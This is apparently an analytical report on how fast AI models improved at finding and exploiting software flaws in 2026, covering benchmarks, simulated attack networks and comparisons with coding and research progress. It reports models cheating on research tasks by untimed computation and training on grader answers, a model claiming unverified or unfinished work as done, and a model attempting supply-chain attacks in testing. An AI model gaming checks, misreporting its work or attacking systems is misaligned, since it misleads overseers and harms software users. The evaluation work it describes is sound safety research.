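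Some tests added to the confusion because both companies' models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference, but only after several weeks of argument.

### Did models get better at finding flaws?

Anthropic claimed a leap in vulnerability discovery as well as in exploit development. Exploit development has public benchmarks that the best models haven't saturated, but Epoch AI found no such benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Most of the evidence on discovery therefore comes from counts of flaws found in real software.

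Epoch AI tracked publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find any new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

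However, people also searched much harder. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme. In the OpenBSD search, Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times for just under $20,000 and found the old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. An organisation that pays for ten times as many runs will find more flaws with any reasonably good model.

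Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. Opus 4.6 had reported 112 bugs in Firefox to Mozilla, all of them real. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview. It does suggest that part of the difficulty is searching the whole program, which a developer can pay for.

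The best-known counterexample is curl, a code library for transferring data over the internet. Security experts have examined curl about as thoroughly as any software, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI models had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. It is also possible that curl had hardly any flaws left, in which case even a perfect tool would have found little, and one project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

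A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. Anthropic's crash test comes closest, since it gave each model one run at each entry point, though it didn't hold the cost of those runs constant. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6. If a crash counts as finding a fault, that is a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the change in exploits.

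Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws mostly in the quality of its reports. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of human time. Part of this improvement comes from its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues had human experts check 198 of its reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

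### AISI's time horizons

AISI measures security skill by time horizon, as METR does for software, but uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Its tasks are small and self-contained, such as finding a way into a single web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses of the time needed for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

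In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. This raised the implied growth in the horizon from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model puts the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above either trend. The test has too few hard tasks to measure how far above. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and also the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text a model could process per task. AISI deliberately set that limit low, and without it, success rates are too high to calculate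 a time horizon.

AISI didn't know whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The revision from 8 to 4.7 months is a reason to be cautious about any claim of being "ahead of trend", because the trend had already steepened before either model came out.

### Simulated networks

A real attack usually passes through many computers, so AISI also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. Cooling Tower simulates the network of a site with industrial equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

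| Model | Full attacks on The Last Ones | Full attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, a gap of three or more successes would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones. But the results on both ranges point in the same direction, as do Epoch AI's.

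The average number of steps completed rose less sharply than the number of full attacks. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while the early Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. All the models in that report were still making progress when they reached the limit on text, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

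Both ranges were easy targets in that nobody was defending them and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and started to build harder ranges.

### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as building exploits. The next large rise came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

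Both companies' models have scores on one benchmark, CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular. It tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish, recovering when something fails. Irregular told Epoch AI in June that scores were comparable across developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides the figures for the OpenAI models.

| Model | Success rate on CyScenarioBench |
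|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

If the test didn't change over the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than a model three months older, and GPT-6 Astra then more than doubled Sol's score.

Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score may not be comparable with Mythos Preview's result of 21 of 41 flaws fully exploited, because the two may come from different tests. MindFort, a security company, describes the test that GPT-6 Astra completed as covering 20 flaws in 13 releases of Chrome.

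OpenAI had a version of ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, because the original could no longer distinguish between the best models. According to the Italian company noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, which suggests there was still room for improvement. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, perhaps because browser defences have improved. Alternatively, the model may have learned something about the older flaws from its training data, which would have been impossible for most of the newer ones. The two scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

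noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview in May. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have allowed more time or used different settings. If only about 65% of the flaws can be exploited, GPT-6 Astra had already exploited about two-thirds of those.

### Real targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark avoids the problem of old flaws by using current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Nobody plants a weakness or knows in advance that an exploitable one exists. The model gets a goal, such as running its own code on a database server, and has to find a way to achieve it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

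| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't predict AI performance very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty group.

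In these tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database system, and the model built an exploit for it that let it run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Both models were tested on the same targets, so this is better evidence of improvement at finding flaws than the flaw counts from Project Glasswing.

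GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks about avoiding detection (52% versus 51%), while scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target, one with every reasonable defence in place.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range meant to stay difficult for some time. It imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a planted weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy has none and follows many standard defensive practices, so AISI didn't know when it began testing whether there was a way through.

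AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

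An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs only one time in 20, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the step from none to all may partly reflect the limits AISI set.

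A more important limit is that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. About one in 12 of these requests still gets past Astra, but a two-day attack requires the model to comply repeatedly, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

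Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a real team a lot of time to notice something, and avoiding detection is the skill that Irregular found almost unchanged.

Because of a mistake in the set-up, the models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The test is therefore much better evidence that they can move through a protected network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

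Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it's hard to say which way the result is biased.

### How dangerous is that?

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. A model qualifies as "Critical" if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

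AISI said that Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly the part about complete attacks. This seems to contradict Irregular, which saw no success against fully hardened targets, but much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy was well protected by the standards of an ordinary company, while Irregular seems to mean a higher standard. The models on Zero Energy also had their accidental foothold. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra could get through many reasonably protected systems but not the best-protected ones.

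By the end of 2026, real attacks had not risen in line with the test scores. In early November the NCSC warned of a coming unprecedented rise in incidents. Software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

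Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. The attackers mostly combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and used them to attack faster and more persistently.

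## How much AI improved at coding and machine-learning research, compared with exploits

Mythos Preview might have improved on Claude Opus 4.6 at exploits in particular, or at everything. Comparing the two models' scores on other kinds of work helps to distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

### Coding

The table compares the two models on three coding tests and two security tests. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test the ability to repair real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on a computer's command line. The coding scores come from *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose.

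| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 82% | 2.4 times |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 times |

Comparing odds of success is fairer than comparing percentage points, because a model that already scores 80% can gain at most 20 points. Odds also fit the formula behind Epoch AI's index, in which a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on a test by the same amount, whatever the model's starting score. Measured this way, the gain in building exploits was clearly the largest, while reproducing known flaws improved no more than coding did.

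The contrast depends on how many of a test's problems a perfect model could solve. If the maximum on SWE-bench Verified were 95%, Mythos Preview would be only 1.1 points short of it, and its odds of success would have risen 15-fold, about as much as on ExploitGym. In an online discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter converted the two SWE-bench scores into time horizons and got a jump from 6 hours to 34 hours. The commenter had never published the method because it could give almost any answer when the true maximum is unknown.

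Faults in a test matter most near the top of the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) that Mythos Preview's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 82% to 92.1% when a corrected version of the test removed some obstacles.

Anthropic was also partly catching up with a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, almost ten points above Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro, where Mythos Preview beat both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by at least 20 points.

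### Small research tasks

Anthropic also gives its models short tasks in machine-learning research. In one, the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In others, it speeds up the training of a small language model, forecasts a series of numbers, trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk, or writes a compiler for a new programming language.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
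|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 190 times | 399 times | 431 times |
| Language-model training speed-up | 31 times | 61 times | 70 times |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Walking robot, best score | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| New compiler, hard tests passed | 66% | 77% | 85% |

The training figures come from a second round of tests in June. Anthropic had found that earlier runs used different processors, which distorted the measured speed.

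Progress on the training task looks fast but steady. The speed-up was 16 times with Opus 4.5, nearly doubled with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and then doubled with Mythos Preview two months after that. On the kernel task, the software around the model mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 427 times with an experimental version of that software, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard version.

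Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat on these tasks. In the training task, it moved the computation to a part of the program that wasn't timed. In the forecasting task, it found the answers the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded runs like these from the final scores.

Outside partners ran a test that was closer to real research, giving the models a machine-learning problem with no published solution. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those four. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of its ideas badly, drew overconfident conclusions, and ran out of time before finding the fifth insight. The testers also warned that this problem may be unusually easy to automate, since it was well defined and gave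 fast, clear feedback.

### Time horizons

On METR's software tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR had few very long tasks, and it had only guessed how long many of them would take a person.

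METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In recent years the best time horizon has doubled about every four months, faster than the seven-month average since 2019. At that pace, 12 hours in February would become 17 hours in April, so the result fits ordinary progress. It also fits a large jump, because the interval is wide and METR didn't test the stronger, later version. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, and the best models already failed few of them.

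METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon of the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours.

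So coding improved very quickly throughout 2026. METR's figures just can't show whether it jumped at Mythos Preview.

### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's version of the capabilities index covers many skills and goes further back. To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time, one before a chosen break and one after it. It then divided the second slope by the first.

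The size of the speedup depends heavily on where the break falls. With a break at Opus 4.5, the index's growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which is 1.86 times as fast. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or about 4.3 times as fast. The second figure is less reliable because only two models, released two months apart, determine the later line.

Later models' scores suggest a single step up, followed by a return to the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 both scored on the old trend line. This is weak evidence, since neither was meant to be Anthropic's strongest model. Mythos 5 is a better test. It scored 161.3 in June, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview when Anthropic recalculated the index. That gain of 2.4 points in two months is close to the 2.6 or so expected at the old pace. The margins of error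 are larger than the gain, but the result is hard to reconcile with a lasting fourfold acceleration.

Anthropic attributes the jump to research by its human staff, but keeps the details secret. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Mowshowitz points to Mythos Preview's size. It is larger than the Opus models, and he thinks its score is about what one would expect from a larger model released when it was. He argues that the break in the trend was Anthropic learning how to train a model of that size usefully. The two explanations are compatible, because the secret research may have made the larger model work.

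### Months ahead of trend

A rough calculation can put general ability and exploits on the same footing, by asking how many months ahead of its own trend each one was. If progress runs $r$ times as fast as before for $t$ months, the lead over the old trend is:

$$\text{months ahead} = (r - 1)\,t$$

With the break at Opus 4.6, $r$ is 4.3 and $t$ is 2, so Anthropic made 8.6 months of progress in two months and ended up 6.6 months ahead. With the break at Opus 4.5, $r$ is 1.86 and $t$ is about 4.5, which gives a lead of 3.9 months. The scores on Anthropic's graph give a similar lead of about four months. They rise from about 153 to about 161, which would have taken six months at the old pace but took two. For security, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's index.

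| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| General ability, break at Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| General ability, break at Opus 4.5 | 3.9 |
| General ability, read from the graph | about 4 |
| Security, mostly exploits (Epoch AI) | about 7 (3 to 13) |

All three figures for general ability fall inside the interval for security. The three figures are also uncertain, since the 95% interval around Mythos Preview's score covers about five months of progress at the old pace. The indices therefore don't clearly show that performance on exploits departed further from its trend than general ability did.

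Raw exploit scores rose much more than coding scores, but Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at exploits, so a moderate gain in skill could multiply the number of successes many times. Coding scores were already too high to rise that much.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the two trends cover different companies. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, whereas Epoch AI's security trend follows the best models from any developer. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the industry, because Claude models had trailed OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has questioned whether the conversion means much. If Naam is right, Mythos Preview's general lead over the industry's trend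 was close to zero, so the improvement at exploits does stand out.

Seven months of progress also adds more skill on a steep trend than on a shallow one, and the two trends start at different dates and use different tests. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't recalculate its trend without any security tests they might include.

Other scales have the same weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Counting months avoids the choice of units, but it only measures how surprising a gain is compared with past progress in the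 same skill.

### Why exploits might come before research

The two skills may have been equally far ahead of trend, but Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview surpassed nearly everyone at exploits and was nowhere near replacing the company's researchers. One explanation is that exploit work is mostly search. An auditor looks for suspicious code, traces what it does, tries to trigger a fault and then tries to exploit it, going back whenever a lead fails. Experts do this faster because they know where to look.

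A model that is worse at judging where to look for vulnerabilities can compensate by searching almost everywhere. A bad lead usually wastes little effort, and running an exploit shows immediately whether it works, so the model can succeed even if few of its attempts do.

The same budget allows far fewer attempts in language-model research than in work on exploits. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training even a small model, with 486 million parameters, at $640, or about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. Anthropic's thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost about as much as 31 of these training runs. The training cost excludes the AI that decides what to try.

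The result of a training run is also harder to interpret. Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results by chance, and a change that helps one model may not help another. A researcher who gets only 31 tries needs good judgement about what to try.

*RE-Bench*, an older experiment by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, gave seven automatically scored research-engineering problems to 61 human experts and to AI models from 2024. With two hours per problem, the best AI set-up scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the AI. The models submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these were worthless, but a few were very good, and on one problem two models beat all nine experts who tried it. Today's models are far stronger, so the point at which experts overtake them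 has surely moved, but the pattern is what one would expect if quick search helps most early on and judgement matters more later.

A common reply is that the comparison is between a narrow task and a whole job. Building exploits is one part of security work, which also involves designing safe systems, deciding what most needs protection and getting people to install fixes. If companies paid bounties for making their AI software run faster, as many already do for finding security flaws, AI might soon win most of the bounties, but people would still say that nobody had automated AI research.

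Anthropic's results support this reply. Mythos Preview did extremely well on kernels and training speed as well as on exploits, so narrow, checkable tasks in both fields became easy for AI at about the same time. The people who judged that AI couldn't yet replace AI researchers were AI researchers themselves, and they may notice the subtleties of their own job more than those of other people's jobs.

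Some narrow skills are more useful by themselves than others. An attacker with a working exploit may need little else, but a company with a faster kernel still has to decide what to train and how. AI's progress on exploits is therefore more dangerous than its progress on coding and machine-learning research, even if the difference in skill is smaller than it appears.

### Rewarding predicted results

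If slow experiments make research hard to use as a training target, a developer could reward a model for results that another model predicts. Lin and colleagues tried this to train a model to propose good changes to the design or training of other language models. An ordinary reinforcement learning run would have needed 25,600 proposals, and testing them all with real training runs would have cost more than $16 million.

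Their method has four steps:

1. Run 100 real experiments and record each change and its effect.
2. Give these records to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which predicts how much each new proposal would help.
3. Use the predictions as rewards to train the first model, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, on groups of eight proposals at a time.
4. Pause three times to run the proposals with the highest predictions as real experiments, about 100 in all, and add the results to the records.

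The reward is a predicted amount rather than a pass or fail, so some proposals in a group of eight usually score higher than others, and the model can learn from most groups.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model with real experiments on tasks it hadn't seen. They measured improvement in bits per byte, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary language models, the trained model's average proposal improved the score by 0.017. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol improved it by 0.0065, and those from the untrained Qwen model made it worse by 0.008. The trained model's advantage was even larger on a family of models that they had left out of training. Generating the training data cost about $40,000.

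The fourth step was essential because, without it, the model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted that a change to the training of a small chatbot would help, but the change did harm. The share of the model's proposals for that chatbot that were of this kind rose from 30% to 79%. In the full method, a real test exposed the mistake and the share fell to 8%.

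The trained model's skill is still modest. About 39% of its proposals for ordinary language models made them worse. Lin and colleagues also tested single suggestions rather than whole research projects, and they used small models. Ideas that work on small models often need retesting at full size. But the method does show that developers can train one part of research judgement, choosing the next experiment, without running every experiment.

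### Work that no program can check

AI models still make errors of judgement on larger, vaguer tasks. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model by its staff and looked for mistakes a competent colleague wouldn't make. In 41, the model stated a guess as a fact without checking it. In 16, it said it had finished or verified work when it hadn't. Once, when an engineer asked it to watch a new software release, it reported "no error signal at all" after looking for only one kind of error. There was a serious incident, and the model then underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

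METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

Stronger models had similar trouble in November. For its update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR reported time horizons of a working week in the same update, so the gap between checkable work and judgement was still wide after seven more months of progress.

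Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's general capabilities index but differed widely in practical usefulness. When graded by hand against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra averaged 65%.

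On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a training scheme that used such a model to judge research would reward the habits it should correct.

### Faster staff and slower progress

AI can speed up research without replacing any researchers. In an informal poll of 130 volunteers from Anthropic's technical staff, respondents estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their work. Anthropic estimated that even if the figure is right, overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale.

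A simple way to express the relationship is:

$$\text{speed-up of progress} = (\text{gain in productivity})^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1, and it is lower when computing power holds research back more. Anthropic hasn't published a value for it, but estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it saw. That implies an exponent of about 0.19, so the fourfold gain from the poll speeds up progress by only 30%. If the exponent were 0.4, the same gain would speed up progress by 74%, and a gain of less than six times would double the pace.

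Anthropic also looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had chosen. By June, Anthropic was reporting that AI sped up its engineering much more than its research judgement, and that the total effect was still well short of a doubling.

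That may have changed by the autumn. A heavily redacted METR study from early November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America notes. A doubling caused by AI is roughly the level that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic. The estimate is tentative, and the redactions make it hard to assess.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. This resembles the explanation that Mythos Preview's jump came from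 its size.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have meant help that the October measurements missed, or the situation may have changed since then. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but this trend covers only models that Google DeepMind had already built.

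## Whether exploit skill was trained for or came as a by-product

Mythos Preview got better at coding and at developing exploits at the same time. The exploit skill may have come from the better coding, or Anthropic may have trained the model for both. If exploit skill is a by-product, every developer that improves its coding models will get some of it, even if the developer doesn't want it. If exploit skill needs its own training, a developer can leave that training out, but anyone with a good coding model can also add it.

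### Anthropic's explanation

When Anthropic announced the model, Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed its security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and added that whatever makes the model better at patching flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

This is plausible because writing a difficult exploit takes many of the same abilities as making a difficult repair. In both cases, the model has to read unfamiliar code, guess why the program misbehaves, test that guess, and keep going for hours. Anthropic also knows details of the model's training that outsiders don't.

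AISI took a similar view when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI saw the result as part of a broader trend of attack skills increasingly emerging from general progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more cautious, saying that further increases could follow quickly if these skills are a by-product. AISI based its view on tests of finished models, not on knowledge of how OpenAI had trained them.

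### The case for direct training

A rival hypothesis, made without inside information, is that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software. Attacks are close to an ideal training target because a program can check whether one worked, and there is a huge amount of real software to practise on. Anthropic had already built isolated test computers and agent software for coding tasks, and it knew how to build security tasks from years of testing its models' security skills. A model that was already good at coding would succeed at some attacks early on, which reinforcement learning needs to get started.

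The hypothesis also relies on precedent. When one skill improves sharply, the cause is usually training aimed at that skill, as happened with competition mathematics and then software repair. A better pretraining run tends to improve many skills by smaller amounts.

This evidence shows that direct training would have worked, but not that Anthropic used it. Anthropic's denial is evidence that it didn't. The company also had a reason not to train on its own security tests, since a model's score on a test means little once the model has been trained on it. But Anthropic could have built new tasks for training instead.

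OpenAI, by contrast, says it trains for security. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*.

That training had little visible effect on two of the three security tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests breaking into web applications, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each). But the predecessor's score left little room for improvement on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI described training the model to find flaws, not to exploit them.

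### A larger model

Mythos Preview is also larger than the Opus models, and outsiders have guessed that it has 10 trillion parameters or more. A larger model can store more information about obscure parts of browsers and operating systems. It also starts post-training with a higher success rate on almost everything, so it may become good at exploits without special security training.

Model size probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because Mythos Preview improved a lot between two saved versions. On Epoch AI's security index, the early version was about three months ahead of trend and the later one about seven. Testers could use the early version to carry out long attacks, so Anthropic had presumably finished pretraining by then. If so, roughly four of the seven months came from later post-training. The margins of error are wide, and it's unclear from the scores whether that post-training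 included security tasks.

### How the explanations overlap

A model that was "not explicitly trained" to write exploits may still have had a lot of practice with security. Real software projects fix security flaws along with other bugs, so a large set of repair tasks from them will include some security fixes, which a developer could count as coding. A developer could also train a model to find and patch flaws for defenders, never reward a working exploit, and truthfully say that it didn't train for exploits.

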